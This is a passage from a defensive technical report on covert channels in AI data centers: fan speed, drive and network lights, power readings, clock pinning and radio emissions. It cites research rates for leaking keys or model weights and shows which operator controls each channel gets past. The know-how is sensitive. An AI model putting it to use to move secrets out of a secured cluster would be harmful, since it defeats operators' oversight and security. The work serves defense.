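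Signaling is also harder on a server that is training a model, because the malware has to let the chip cool as well as heat it, which means holding up the training for seconds at a time. In a synchronous run, every other GPU would have to wait, and the operator would probably notice. The malware can vary the temperature much more freely on a lightly loaded server, such as one that stores keys or schedules jobs, and that server may also hold a more useful secret.

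### What a fixed speed lets through

As long as a fan's speed setting stays fixed, the fan does not respond to heat, so neither a command nor a heavy computation changes its sound.

Servers generally have an override that speeds up the fans when a chip overheats, even if the fan speed is fixed. If the fixed speed is too low, malware can send signals by repeatedly heating a chip until the fans jump to full speed and then letting it cool. To prevent this, the operator has to set the fans fast enough to remove the heat from every chip running at its full TDP, at the highest air temperature the room allows. Ordinary work then cannot trigger the override. If the override activates anyway, a fan has probably failed, the room is too hot, or someone has changed the setting.

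Fixing the pulse width also does not completely fix the fan's speed, which depends slightly on the supply voltage. That voltage may sag when the processors draw more current. The firmware can correct for this by reading the fan's speed signal, although each correction comes a little late. The resulting variation is probably far smaller than the 6% change in the fastest Fansmitter test, but it may not be zero.

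Fixing the fan speed also strengthens a different signal, the temperature of the exhaust air. Air leaves a server warmer than it enters, and at constant airflow the difference is proportional to the power draw. A normal fan curve partly hides changes in power by moving more air when the load rises. With fixed fans, workload changes are therefore easier to detect with a temperature sensor behind the server.

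Guri describes an earlier attack, BitWhisper, in which two adjacent computers exchanged data through heat alone. This channel is slow, and it is easier to block in a data center than in an office. Islam and colleagues estimate that heat takes around 100 seconds to travel from one tenant's servers to another's. They also note that data centers increasingly enclose their hot air, which can remove the path altogether.

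Some sound remains even when fan speeds are fixed. *SoK* (2023), a survey of acoustic side channels, explains that components in a power circuit vibrate as the current through them changes, and that this happens in any digital circuit whose current varies with its workload. This sound is much fainter than a fan's but can change far faster, and only a control on the current could remove it.

An operator could also vary the fan speed at random. Guri tried this in AiR-ViBeR with a program that changed the speed at random times, and the receiver's error rate rose above 30%. By the calculation in the previous section, a 30% error rate still leaves about 12% of the original data rate if the errors are independent, so sending a key would take a little over an hour. Guri notes that malware with deep access to the operating system could disable the program. A fixed speed is simpler and leaves no fan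 signal for the receiver to recover by averaging.

### The energy cost of a fixed speed

Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the speed, because power is proportional to airflow times pressure. Airflow grows in proportion to the speed, and pressure grows with the square of the speed. A fan at 100% speed therefore draws (1 / 0.6)³, or about 4.6, times as much power as the same fan at 60%.

How much this adds to an electricity bill depends on how much of a server's power goes to its fans. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate. It compares two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each, one with air cooling and eight fans, the other with liquid cooling for its processors and four fans. The study measured the power of the whole server and of the GPUs, but not of the fans.

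When the two servers fine-tuned five language models, the air-cooled one drew 6.1 to 6.6 kilowatts. Excluding GPU power, it drew 0.9 to 1.1 kilowatts more than the liquid-cooled one, a difference equal to 14 to 17% of the air-cooled server's total power. Latif and colleagues attribute the gap in server power mainly to the fans. However, the servers had different CPUs, and the gap disappeared when they trained a vision model called X-CLIP, even though the GPUs drew almost as much power as in the language runs. It is therefore plausible but uncertain that fans used about 15% of the air-cooled server's power.

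If the fans did draw 1 kilowatt at 60% speed, they would draw 4.6 kilowatts at full speed, or nearly 600 watts each. That seems too high for a server fan. Either the fans were already running close to full speed, or other components caused much of the gap. The next table is based on the more cautious assumption that all eight fans together draw 1 kilowatt at full speed.

| Speed a fan curve would choose | Fan power at that speed | Extra power if fixed at 100% |
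|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64 watts | 936 watts |
| 60% | 216 watts | 784 watts |
| 80% | 512 watts | 488 watts |
| 100% | 1,000 watts | none |

For a cluster of 1,000 such servers, or 8,000 GPUs, raising fan speed from 60% to 100% would add about 0.8 megawatts. That is 6.9 gigawatt-hours a year, or about $690,000 at the 10 cents a kilowatt-hour that Islam and colleagues assume. The building's cooling system would also have to remove the extra heat. Islam and colleagues mention running fans constantly at maximum speed as a defense but warn that it would waste a huge amount of energy. The added cost is probably more modest for a training cluster, because its servers run under heavy load most of the time and their fans already run fast. The proportional increase would be largest for idle servers.

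The fixed speed can be below 100% as long as it cools the server at its rated power. Latif and colleagues cite measurements showing that demanding AI training used about 76% of an eight-GPU server's rated 10.2 kilowatts. If airflow has to rise in proportion to server power, fans set for the full rating would draw (1 / 0.76)³, or about 2.3, times as much power as fans that followed the actual load.

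Choosing a lower fan speed to save electricity can slow computation. In a two-hour stress test, the air-cooled GPUs reached 72°C and averaged 46 trillion calculations a second each, compared with 54 trillion for the liquid-cooled GPUs, which stayed at or below 50°C. Latif and colleagues think the hotter chips lowered their clock frequency, although the study did not record it. In the fine-tuning runs, the difference in computing rate was 1% or less. A high fixed fan speed would therefore do little to speed up ordinary training, while a low one could slow it whenever the load rose.

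### Fans that remain in liquid-cooled racks

Liquid cooling avoids most of this penalty but doesn't always eliminate the fans. In the liquid-cooled server that Latif and colleagues tested, coolant cooled the CPUs and GPUs, while the four remaining fans cooled parts such as memory and storage. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes earlier liquid-cooled servers as hybrids of this kind and presents a newer design that also liquid-cools the remaining components. Lenovo's manual for one GPU server shows a fan control board even in the version with coolant hoses for NVIDIA's B200 GPUs.

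In a hybrid server, the fans remove only a small part of the heat, so running them at a fixed high speed uses little extra power. An indirect sender also has less influence over them, since most of the GPUs' heat leaves in the liquid. The sender could still try to warm the memory or drives by moving a lot of data.

The GPUs now heat the coolant, so if a pump's speed follows the coolant's temperature, an indirect sender could vary the GPUs' load to change the pump's speed, as it could with the fans. This channel would be slow, because the tested server's coolant loop holds 16.3 liters, and a 3-kilowatt change in load would take about 20 seconds to warm it by 1°C, even if nothing carried the heat away. An operator who fixes the fan speeds should still check what controls the pumps and the fans on any heat exchanger at the back of the rack.

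## Restricting software access to fans, lights and power limits

Fixing a fan's speed, limiting power or turning off a light helps only if malware cannot reverse the change. On a GPU server, software can reach these controls through the operating system's drivers, the BMC, the GPU maker's tools and the network card, and blocking one route leaves the others open.

Most of the ways software can control fans, lights and power limits require root, the administrator account on a Linux machine. That stops an ordinary program, but a capable attacker's malware may gain root by exploiting a flaw, or start with it if the operator runs the infected software as root. The most valuable restrictions are therefore the ones that root on the server cannot undo.

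### Routes from a program to the hardware

A driver can write directly to the chip that controls a fan, usually over one of the slow buses that connect small chips on a motherboard. On a server, the BMC normally runs the fans, so the operator can often remove such a driver without losing anything. Malware with root access could install its own driver unless the operating system accepts only signed drivers.

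The operating system can also send commands to the BMC through the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), an older standard for managing servers. IPMI requires a password over the management network but usually not over the connection inside the server. On many servers, root can therefore change fan settings or flash the identification light with the privileges of a BMC administrator. Some manufacturers provide a BMC setting that disables the internal connection or limits it to harmless commands. Operators should use this setting where it is available, because it takes these controls away from root.

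NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which have their own processor and BMC, similarly protect one control, the power cap. NVIDIA disables changes to the cap by default, and only someone logged in to the BMC as its administrator can enable them.

Redfish, the newer standard for managing servers, works through web requests. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, it is on by default in DGX H100 servers for users with administrator privileges. On the later DGX B200, NVIDIA lists power capping, BMC configuration and user account management among Redfish's functions. An operator can keep Redfish on a separate management network and give monitoring software read-only accounts. The administrator password should also stay off the servers, because some of them connect their operating system to Redfish internally. Malware that found the password in a script on such a server could use it without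 reaching the management network.

For GPUs, the usual tool is nvidia-smi, a command-line program that comes with the driver. NVIDIA requires root access to set a power limit, lock a clock frequency, choose a target temperature or change the indicator light on certain GPU enclosures. Administrators can relax some of these restrictions. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Using NVML API on HPC cluster without root access*, a researcher who wanted to save energy by changing GPU clocks on a shared cluster understood that an administrator could open such settings to ordinary users. Operators of sensitive clusters should check that the restrictions are still in place.

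A GPU's power limit can come from its own firmware, from nvidia-smi on the server, or from the BMC. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* explains that the GPU applies the lowest of the three. Root on the server therefore cannot exceed a limit the operator sets through the BMC, but it can set a lower one. Suppose a GPU accepts limits from 200 to 700 watts and the operator caps it at 500. Malware with root could switch the limit between 200 and 500 watts, and a busy GPU's power draw would follow. Capping the GPU at 200 watts would prevent this but slow it drastically.

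| Route | What software can change | Access it normally needs | How an operator can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard driver | Fan speed, on some machines | Root | Remove the driver and accept only signed ones |
| IPMI inside the server | Fans, identification light, sometimes a power cap | Root, with no BMC password | Disable or restrict the internal connection |
| Redfish | Power caps, BMC settings, user accounts | BMC administrator account | Separate network, read-only accounts for monitoring |
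| nvidia-smi | GPU power limit, clocks, power smoothing | Root | Run jobs without root, set an upper limit through the BMC |
| Network card | Link and activity lights | Root, or control of the card's driver or firmware | Fix the lights in the card's stored settings |
| Drive-location light | A light that marks one drive for a technician | Root or BMC administrator account | Allow it only during maintenance |
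| Drive activity light | Blinks with every read or write | Permission to use the drive | Cover or disconnect the light |

### Lights on drives, switches and network cards

Three experiments from Ben-Gurion University show why an operator might restrict software access to lights, and that doing so works for only some lights.

In the first, *LED-it-GO*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) used the light that blinks when a computer reads or writes its hard drive. They found no reliable general way for software to control this light directly, so their program turned it on by reading data from the drive. On three desktop computers, the light could blink up to about 5,800 times a second, far too fast for a person to notice. A light sensor up to several meters away could receive up to 4,000 bits a second.

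Blocking software commands to the light would not have stopped this sender, because it didn't use any. Guri and colleagues describe it as ordinary user-level code, although their prototype also changed the computer's disk-cache settings, which normally requires root access. Malware without root access could still make the light blink, but probably with less precise timing.

The lights on network equipment are easier to control directly. In *xLED* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2017), code on a home router sent data through the router's lights. The code was either altered firmware or a script that an infected computer started after logging in remotely. One light sent 32 bits to a light sensor in 9 milliseconds, or about 3,555 bits a second, with fewer than 5% of the bits wrong. The sensor could also distinguish eight levels of brightness from seven lights, which the team calculated would allow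 about 10,000 bits a second.

The three routers ran open-source firmware that lets software easily switch the lights on and off. The switches in an AI cluster may not run such firmware, and the team notes that its Wi-Fi routers were not typical of air-gapped networks. But a switch has rows of lights that blink all day, and in a data hall they often face an aisle.

*ETHERLED* (Guri, 2022) describes how malware can send data through the lights beside a computer's network socket. Malware that controls the network card's driver or firmware can send 100 bits a second. Slower methods use ordinary administrative functions. Changing the connection speed, which requires root, changes the light's color and sends 1 bit a second. Turning the connection on and off, or using the function that blinks a card's light so that a technician can find it, sends up to 2. On a server in a synchronous training run,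 repeatedly changing the speed or dropping the connection would probably interrupt the whole job, so the blink function seems the most practical of the slower methods.

An attacker needs a light sensor or a fast camera to receive data at the highest rates. An ordinary video camera takes 30 frames a second and needs two or three frames to read each bit, so it can receive only 10 to 15 bits a second from one light.

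| Experiment | How malware changed the light | Highest reported rate for one light | Rate to a 30-frame security camera | Time to send a 256-bit key to that camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-it-GO | By reading the drive | 4,000 bits a second | 15 bits a second | 17 seconds |
| xLED | By running code on the router | 3,555 bits a second | 15 bits a second | 17 seconds |
| ETHERLED | Through the network card's driver or firmware | 100 bits a second | 10 bits a second (calculated) | 26 seconds |

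Even the slow camera is fast enough to receive a key. Guri puts the range at 30 meters for a high-end security camera and 100 meters or more for telescopes and special lenses. The camera also needs a clear view of the light, which no one outside a windowless hall has. The most likely receiver in such a hall may be the operator's own security camera. Guri cites a 2021 case in which hackers got into more than 150,000 cameras in hospitals, police departments, schools and other organizations. The attacker would still have to get the recording off the camera network.

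All three papers suggest keeping cameras away from the lights and covering the lights with black tape. Tape works equally well whether malware commands the light or makes it blink by moving data. It also requires no trust in the server's software, so it is better than a firmware lock wherever technicians can do without the light.

For network cards, Guri also proposes reprogramming the card's stored settings so that the light's color and blinking never change. The light then no longer follows traffic, which stops both kinds of sender. However, malware that can rewrite the settings can restore the blinking, so the operator also needs to protect the card's memory against changes from the server.

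The other proposals seem weaker. Random blinking only adds noise, which a patient sender can overcome. Software that watches for suspicious light commands runs on the infected machine, where malware in the core of the operating system can evade it. A camera that watches the lights for hidden patterns would raise many false alarms, because normal traffic makes the lights blink constantly. Guri proposes having the switch at the other end of the cable flag frequent speed changes. This is more promising, because malware on the server does not control the switch, but it would catch only the slowest of his methods.

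### Power smoothing as a possible transmitter

Locking a setting is harder when the setting is itself a protection. NVIDIA's power smoothing, which a later section explains, keeps a GPU's power draw above a chosen floor and limits how fast it can rise or fall. These limits could weaken a signal in the current. But malware that can change the settings could vary an idle GPU's power draw by raising and lowering the floor. The malware would not need to run a program on the GPU, so it would not appear in a list of the GPU's running jobs.

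Malware could also turn smoothing off, vary the GPU's workload to send its message, and turn smoothing back on. None of the experiments described so far used either method, but both should be possible given what the controls do.

NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* explains how software on the server can control power smoothing on Blackwell and newer GPUs. The software can turn smoothing on or off, choose one of several stored profiles, or change the values within a profile. Each action requires root or administrator permission. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* adds that users can set the parameters with nvidia-smi or through Redfish. An operator therefore has to block these changes both on the server and over the management network.

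The two routes are meant for different users. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes a profile that developers program from within the server and the cloud provider programs from outside. This arrangement suits protecting the electricity grid, because both parties want the feature to work. It suits a security control less well, because the malware is on the same servers as the developers' software.

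An operator would want a setting made through the BMC to override anything root does. NVIDIA's documentation includes a value labeled "Admin override not set", which suggests that an override exists, but it does not specify whether the override stops root from changing a profile or turning smoothing off. An operator can test this by setting a profile through the BMC and then trying to change it as root on the server.

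A rule that the strictest setting wins, like the one for power limits, would stop root from lowering the floor below the operator's setting, but malware could still signal by raising the floor and then lowering it back to that setting. The operator needs a lock that blocks changes in both directions.

Locked settings may also depend on software that malware can reach. When the workload on an NVIDIA GB300 drops, a software driver turns on the hardware that burns the extra power. If that driver runs in the server's operating system, malware with full control of the operating system might be able to interfere with it without changing any settings.

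The simplest precaution is to run training jobs without root. In a virtual machine, this means checking what the guest's root account can do. Choukse and colleagues note that most virtual machines from large cloud providers have direct access to their GPUs, so a guest administrator may be able to use the same controls as root on the host.

### Restricting what programs can read

The locks described so far stop software from changing settings. An operator may also need to stop software from reading settings or sensors, because the receiver can be another program on the same machine. Suppose one isolated program handles an encryption key, and another writes log files that leave the secure area. Malware in the first program can encode the key by varying its workload, and malware in the second can read the key from the power sensor and write it to the log files, without any microphone or camera.

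In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues showed how much such readings can reveal. Intel's processors report their energy use through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which ordinary Linux programs could read. By taking many readings, the team could distinguish different instructions and even different data in the same instruction. This was a side channel rather than a covert channel. In one attack, the team recovered RSA encryption keys from SGX, Intel's protected-memory feature, according to eeNews Europe's *Tool attacks Intel chips via power meter*.

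Intel's *2020.2 IPU* (2020), a security advisory, describes two flaws with separate fixes. One, in the Linux driver, gave ordinary users access to energy readings. Ubuntu's *Platypus* (2020) lists corrected versions of the operating system and a single command that makes the energy files readable only by root.

The other flaw was that root could still use the readings to attack SGX. Intel therefore changed the processors' microcode, the firmware that controls how they carry out instructions, to report less revealing values when SGX is on. eeNews Europe describes these values as estimates from a model instead of measurements, whereas the survey cited earlier describes them as readings with random noise added. According to Ubuntu, the update also stopped some computers from starting.

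Limiting the files to root stops an ordinary program from using them as a covert channel's receiver. Filtering mainly hides the small power differences caused by different instructions and data, but malware can signal by switching between heavy work and idling, a change so large that any useful power estimate has to show it.

A 2022 update added a switch for the filtering. According to Red Hat's *Intel February 2022 Microcode Update*, software can turn it on, but nobody can turn it off until the next restart. The same design would suit fan speeds, power limits and smoothing profiles. The operator would apply the settings as the server starts, before any other software runs, and root could not change them afterward. Malware could still restart the server, but the operator would easily notice a restart during a training run.

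GPU power readings are less restricted. NVIDIA says that changing a GPU's power limit requires root but mentions no such requirement for reading its power, and nvidia-smi can repeat a reading at intervals set in milliseconds. Choukse and colleagues found that readings are available every 1 to 100 milliseconds, but only the 100-millisecond ones are reliable. At one bit per reliable reading, a sender would transmit 10 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 26 seconds.

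The monitoring system can also act as a receiver. If a BMC records power once a minute and sends the figures to a database outside the secure area, malware could send one bit with each record and leak a key in 4.3 hours. The operator can make this harder by keeping the detailed records inside the secure area or by exporting only hourly averages, in which case leaking the same key would take more than ten days.

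None of these restrictions affects a clamp on the power cable or a microphone beside the rack.

### Senders that need no permission

Blocking software commands to fans, lights and power limits does not stop an indirect sender, which signals by varying its own workload and needs no special permission to do so. A lock on the GPU power limit therefore makes little difference against malware already running on the GPU. It matters more against malware that has root on the server but no access to the GPU's jobs. Locks also stop malware from undoing other protections, such as a fixed fan speed.

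### What operators lose

Technicians use the drive-location light to find a failed drive in a hall with thousands of them, and the network card's lights to check whether a cable is working. Guri calls taping or disconnecting the lights less practical for this reason. An operator could use the BMC to keep the location lights off except during maintenance, and remove any cameras with a view of the rack before turning the lights on. Technicians would also need accurate labels and records of where each drive is.

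Software control of power limits is harder to give up. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes management software, DPS, that uses Redfish to set power limits for whole servers and for their GPUs, processors and memory. If the operator locks these limits, DPS can no longer move power to the servers that need it or reduce the draw when the supply is short. Choukse and colleagues also want a fast safety system that detects dangerous power swings and can slow GPUs or cut their power. An operator who needs such a system cannot block every change. The operator could accept power commands from only one well-protected management computer, but that computer would then become a target.

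Restricting access to readings makes faults harder to find. A GPU that runs slowly because it is hot or short of power delays the whole training run, and engineers normally look for it in the temperature, clock and power figures. They can still do so if a root-only service collects the data and passes on what they need. Filtering is more disruptive because it changes the figures for everyone. Tarara points out in *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering* that software developers rely on RAPL for accurate energy measurements. Maya, the power-disguising system described earlier, reads the same energy counters to steady the processor, so filtered values could make it less accurate.

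## Pinned and randomized clock frequencies

Malware can still signal through its own workload when fans, lights and power settings are locked. Clock controls act more directly on these signals, because a processor's clock frequency affects how much power the workload draws and which radio signals the hardware gives off.

A processor works in steps, and its clock frequency is the number of steps it takes per second. Most processors change this frequency constantly through dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), which speeds up the clock when there is work to do and slows it down when there isn't. DVFS also adjusts the supply voltage, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), the automatic setting on GPUs runs the clock at the highest frequency that the power and temperature limits allow.

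An operator can override a processor's automatic power management by pinning the clock at one frequency, changing the frequency at random, or disabling the idle states that the processor enters when it has no work. Many chips already use spread-spectrum clocking, a small deliberate sweep of the frequency that helps them pass limits on radio interference.

### How much of the power swing pinning removes

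The power that a chip spends on switching its circuits is roughly:

P ≈ αCV²f

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, and C is the capacitance of the circuits, which depends on the chip's design. The switching activity, α, is the share of the circuits that switch in a typical clock cycle. Voltage matters most because power depends on its square. If a 10% rise in frequency requires a 5% rise in voltage, power rises by about 21%.

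Pinning the clock fixes the frequency f and, for the most part, the voltage V, but not the switching activity α, which depends on what the program is doing. Pothukuchi and colleagues point out that all power-analysis attacks rely on the link between switching activity and power, and malware can control that activity directly by computing or idling.

The NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU with a 300-watt limit, gives a rough idea of how much this leaves. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a study of what GPU sensors reveal about AI models, includes a status reading of 79 watts from an A40 in its highest performance state. The paper doesn't give the load or the clock frequency, so the example below assumes that the GPU was idle at a high pinned frequency. It also assumes a draw of 300 watts when busy, 30 watts when idle with automatic clocks, and 60 watts at a pinned frequency for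 everything other than switching.

At the high pinned frequency, switching then uses 240 watts when the GPU is busy and 19 watts when it is idle. The last row of the table is for a case where the operator pins the clock 30% lower and the voltage falls by 15%, which halves the switching power.

| Clock setting | Busy | Idle | Swing | Signal power compared with automatic clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
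| Automatic | 300 watts | 30 watts | 270 watts | 100% |
| Pinned high | 300 watts | 79 watts | 221 watts | 67% |
| Pinned 30% lower | 180 watts | 70 watts | 110 watts | 17% |

Pinning the clock high leaves 82% of the swing. If the signal was originally 20 times as strong as the noise, this cuts the malware's data rate by only about 12%, based on the Shannon–Hartley formula. Pinning the clock low cuts the data rate by about half, but it also slows the GPU by up to 30%.

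A processor's magnetic field, heat output and current draw vary with its power consumption, so a clock control changes all three by similar proportions. Radio signals behave differently because they come from clocks and voltage regulators that switch at regular intervals.

| Control | Radio signals | Magnetic field, heat and supply current |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned frequency | Stops changes in the clock's frequency, but not in its strength | Somewhat smaller swings |
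| Disabled idle states | With a pinned frequency, keeps the CPU regulator's signal on all the time | Smaller swings, because the processor never rests |
| Random frequency changes | Adds changes that a nearby radio may be able to follow | Adds noise |
| Spread-spectrum clocking | Spreads the clock's signal over a slightly wider band | Almost no effect |

### What pinning stops

Pinning works best against a direct sender that uses the frequency itself as the signal. *DVFS as a Security Failure of TrustZone-enabled Heterogeneous SoC* (2019) describes such a sender on a small Arm chip. TrustZone separates sensitive software on these chips from everything else. Malicious code in the trusted part switched the processor between frequencies, and an electromagnetic probe near the chip picked up the changes. Sweeping the probe over the chip by hand was enough to find a strong signal.

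A fixed frequency would have removed this signal, but only if the malware could not change it. The malicious code was in the driver that controls the frequency, so a lock in the same driver would have been useless. Similarly, malware with root access could release a clock lock that the operator had set on an NVIDIA GPU from the server.

Pinning can also stop one program from signaling to another through the clock. In the POWERT channel, which Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) describe, two programs share a processor with a limited power budget. The sender either runs a heavy load or stays idle, and the receiver times a task of known length to detect slowdowns. If the operator pins the clock at a frequency that every core can sustain at once, the sender's load no longer slows the receiver this way, though the two programs could still affect each other by competing for memory.

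Hertzbleed, an attack disclosed in 2022, exploits a similar effect as a side channel. Programmers often protect encryption keys by writing code that takes the same number of steps whatever the key. But different data makes a processor draw slightly different amounts of power, and DVFS can respond by changing the clock frequency, so the same number of steps takes a different amount of time. Schneier on Security's *Hertzbleed* explains that an attacker can learn about a server's power draw without measuring equipment, by timing its replies to chosen requests. *Hot Pixels* (2023) examines whether GPUs and fast Arm chips have similar leaks that software can read.

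An air gap blocks such requests from outside, but a less trusted program inside it might still be able to send them. Pinning the clock frequency should stop this leak, because each step then takes the same time regardless of the data.

A pinned clock stays fixed only while the chip remains below its power and temperature limits. Processors slow down when they reach those limits, so if the clock is pinned too high, malware can make it vary by running a heavy workload. An operator should therefore choose a frequency that the chip can sustain under its most demanding workload, with the cooling air or liquid at its highest permitted temperature.

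A power cap cannot replace pinning because it sets only a maximum power draw, and the clock can still rise and fall while the GPU stays under it. A low cap could make a leak like Hertzbleed worse, because the GPU would reach the cap more often and adjust its clock each time.

GPUs also have separate core and memory clocks, so an operator who pins one still has to check the other. *StarSD* (2026), a study of how to speed up language models, locked a GPU's core clock at 2,400 megahertz and used a simple check to confirm that the lock was working, recording the measured frequency before each run.

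### Why disabling idle states matters

Pinning a CPU's clock fixes its performance state but doesn't prevent it from entering idle states. On Intel processors, the performance states, called P-states, set the frequency and voltage while the processor is working. The idle states, called C-states, stop the clock to unused parts of the chip and, in the deeper states, lower the voltage.

In *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations*, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues used a signal from the voltage regulator, which converts a supply of 10 to 20 volts into the roughly 1 volt that the processor needs. The regulator does this by passing a burst of current every 1 to 4 microseconds. These bursts produce a radio signal at 250 kilohertz to 1 megahertz, with weaker copies at multiples of that frequency.

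When the processor is idle, the regulator skips some bursts to save energy, and the radio signal fades. A program with no special privileges can therefore switch the signal on and off by alternating between arithmetic and sleep.

The team tested six laptops from five manufacturers, running Windows, macOS and Linux. They used a $25 radio receiver and a homemade coil that cost less than $5 at 10 centimeters. They used a $200 loop antenna for greater distances, with a radius of 30 centimeters, small enough to hide in a briefcase.

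| Receiver position | Bits a second | Share of bits wrong | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimeters, fastest laptop | 3,700 | 3% | 0.07 seconds |
| 1 meter | 1,872 | 0.9% | 0.14 seconds |
| 2.5 meters | 1,110 | 0.8% | 0.23 seconds |
| 1.5 meters, through an office wall | 821 | 0.6% | 0.31 seconds |

The paper's text gives an error rate below 0.1% for the fastest case, but its results list 3%. The two Windows laptops reached only about 980 bits a second at 10 centimeters, because Windows cannot time short sleeps as precisely. Heavy background work slowed the other laptops by 15% on average. A long stretch of intense work by other programs could force the sender to slow down further or pause, so a busy server would probably be harder to send from than an idle laptop.

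The team then changed the power settings in the BIOS. Disabling either the P-states or the C-states alone did not change the data rate, because the processor could still switch between a high-power and a low-power state. With both disabled, the regulator's signal became stronger but stayed on whatever the program was doing.

This is good evidence that combining the two settings works against this channel and that pinning alone does not, although it comes only from laptops. Disabling both sets of states removes the on-off pattern, but some variation probably remains. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found weaker changes in the regulator's signal between different kinds of activity, and a patient sender might still use these.

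The BIOS settings also cover only the CPU. A GPU has its own voltage regulators, which still respond to its workload. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues suggest disabling the states only briefly, during sensitive computations, because the processor uses much more energy and runs hotter without them. That could suit a server that handles a key for a few seconds at a time.

The sender can be a neural network instead of ordinary malware. *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel* describes a network designed to take a different amount of time for each answer. A receiver near the air-gapped computer can measure that time from the computer's electromagnetic emissions and work out the answer. The network leaks its answers just by running, so the operator would have no separate program to detect. Disabling both sets of states might hide the moment when the CPU finishes, but the network would still take a different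 amount of time for each answer.

### A fixed clock can expose memory traffic

Pinning a GPU's clocks can replace one radio leak with another that is more useful to an attacker. In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested six consumer graphics cards, three from AMD and three from NVIDIA. They could hardly detect the core clock, but the memory clock, which times reads and writes to memory, produced a strong signal.

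This memory clock runs at one of a few set frequencies, which on NVIDIA's RTX 3060 are 405, 810, 5,001, 7,301 and 7,501 megahertz. The card switches between them as its workload changes, so a signal disappears from one part of the radio spectrum and appears in another. The team used the timing of these switches to identify which website a person was visiting, with up to 93.2% accuracy from 6 meters away.

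Fixing the NVIDIA cards at a single level, their highest, stopped the original leak, but a new signal appeared. Its frequency was one-eighth of the memory's data rate, and its strength rose and fell with the amount of data the GPU was reading and writing. On the RTX 3060, the accuracy of website identification rose from 63.9% to 89.1%.

Zhan and colleagues think the new signal leaked more because memory traffic shows what happens within each task, while a change of level shows little more than when the load rises or falls. The timing results fit this explanation. With automatic clocks, the team could distinguish two keystrokes 30 milliseconds apart on the RTX 3060, while with a fixed level, 20 milliseconds was enough on any of the NVIDIA cards. The team did not find the new signal on the AMD cards.

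*FASE* (Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic, 2015) reports that some of the strongest and farthest-reaching radio leaks arise when processor or memory activity changes the strength of a steady signal, such as a clock. Pinning the clock frequency provides such a signal, and a receiver can tune to it once and stay there.

The website test demonstrated a side channel, but malware could deliberately send data through the same signal by reading and writing memory in bursts. At one bit every 20 milliseconds, a 256-bit key would take about five seconds to send. This estimate is based on the keystroke timing, and no one in the study tested it.

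It is also unclear how well the result applies to an AI cluster, because all six cards were consumer models with separate memory chips spread around the processor. NVIDIA's H100 and similar data-center GPUs have memory in the same package as the processor, with much shorter connections, which probably changes both the frequencies and the strength of the signal. Operators who pin the clocks on these GPUs should measure radio emissions before and after.

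Zhan and colleagues suggest making DVFS less responsive to workload changes, so that short tasks don't change the level. Like slow averaging in a fan curve, this reduces the information leaked but still lets the level vary. They also taped shielding fabric to the computer's case, which weakened the signal, but their signal processing could still recover the pattern. They therefore recommend more carefully designed cases.

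Pinning the clock also does not stop the calculations themselves from leaking information. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) set the GPU on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer board, to 920 megahertz and held a probe over its exposed chip. From the radio signal, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image-recognition network. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, though for one weight, combining several calculations reduced this to about 10,000. They also chose the network's inputs to make the task easier. The fixed frequency probably helped too, because each calculation came at nearly the same point in every recording.

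The team also used an antenna to record radio emissions from an RTX 4090, a fast consumer GPU, while it ran a language model with a billion parameters. They recorded from 25 centimeters and from 1 meter through a sheet of glass, and statistical tests found that the signal depended on the model's weights. This is far from copying a frontier model, but it shows that data can affect the radio emissions measured away from the chip. A frequency setting does not change which data the GPU processes.

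### Random frequencies

Changing the clock at random adds noise to the power draw. The GPU in the worked example would use 120 watts for switching whether it was fully busy at the lower pinned frequency or half busy at the higher one. A receiver that measures only power cannot distinguish the two cases.

A receiver that can also detect the clock frequency can remove the noise that randomizing it adds. Each frequency f normally has one matching voltage V, so an attacker who knows f can look up V. Dividing the switching power by V²f then leaves αC, which is the workload's signal.

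*Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), a survey of defenses for security chips, traces this weakness through a series of designs. The first, from 2005, varied the voltage and frequency of an encryption chip at random, but its designers did not test it against a real attack. Other researchers then showed that an attacker could detect the frequencies and work out the voltages, and proposed varying the voltage at a constant frequency. A later design pushed voltages and frequencies beyond their normal safe range and added circuits to correct the resulting errors. The survey calls the results preliminary, and they come from small encryption chips.

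Reading the clock from a distance may be difficult. Zhan and colleagues could hardly detect a GPU's core clock, but Horvath and colleagues detected signals at the RTX 4090's usual core frequency from up to a meter away. Horvath's group still found a slightly weaker leak at that frequency after the card had moved to a higher one under heavier load. An attacker with only a clamp on the power cable wouldn't see the clock directly and would have to treat its random changes as noise, but could repeat the message and average the copies to reduce the noise.

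The best evidence from full-sized computers comes from Maya's tests, in which choosing a random frequency and amount of idle time for each run slowed programs by 63% on average but still left them easy to identify. A frequency that stays the same throughout a run mostly rescales the power trace without changing its shape.

Faster frequency changes would disturb the shape more. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* reports that many kinds of hardware can now change frequency more quickly, and may soon be able to change it every few hundred or even few dozen instructions. Faster switching would also help malware that has permission to set the clock, so an operator would have to protect that control more carefully.

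Random clock frequencies seem a poor defense for a training cluster without feedback like Maya's, especially since a synchronous run would go only as fast as the chip assigned the lowest frequency.

### Spread-spectrum clocking

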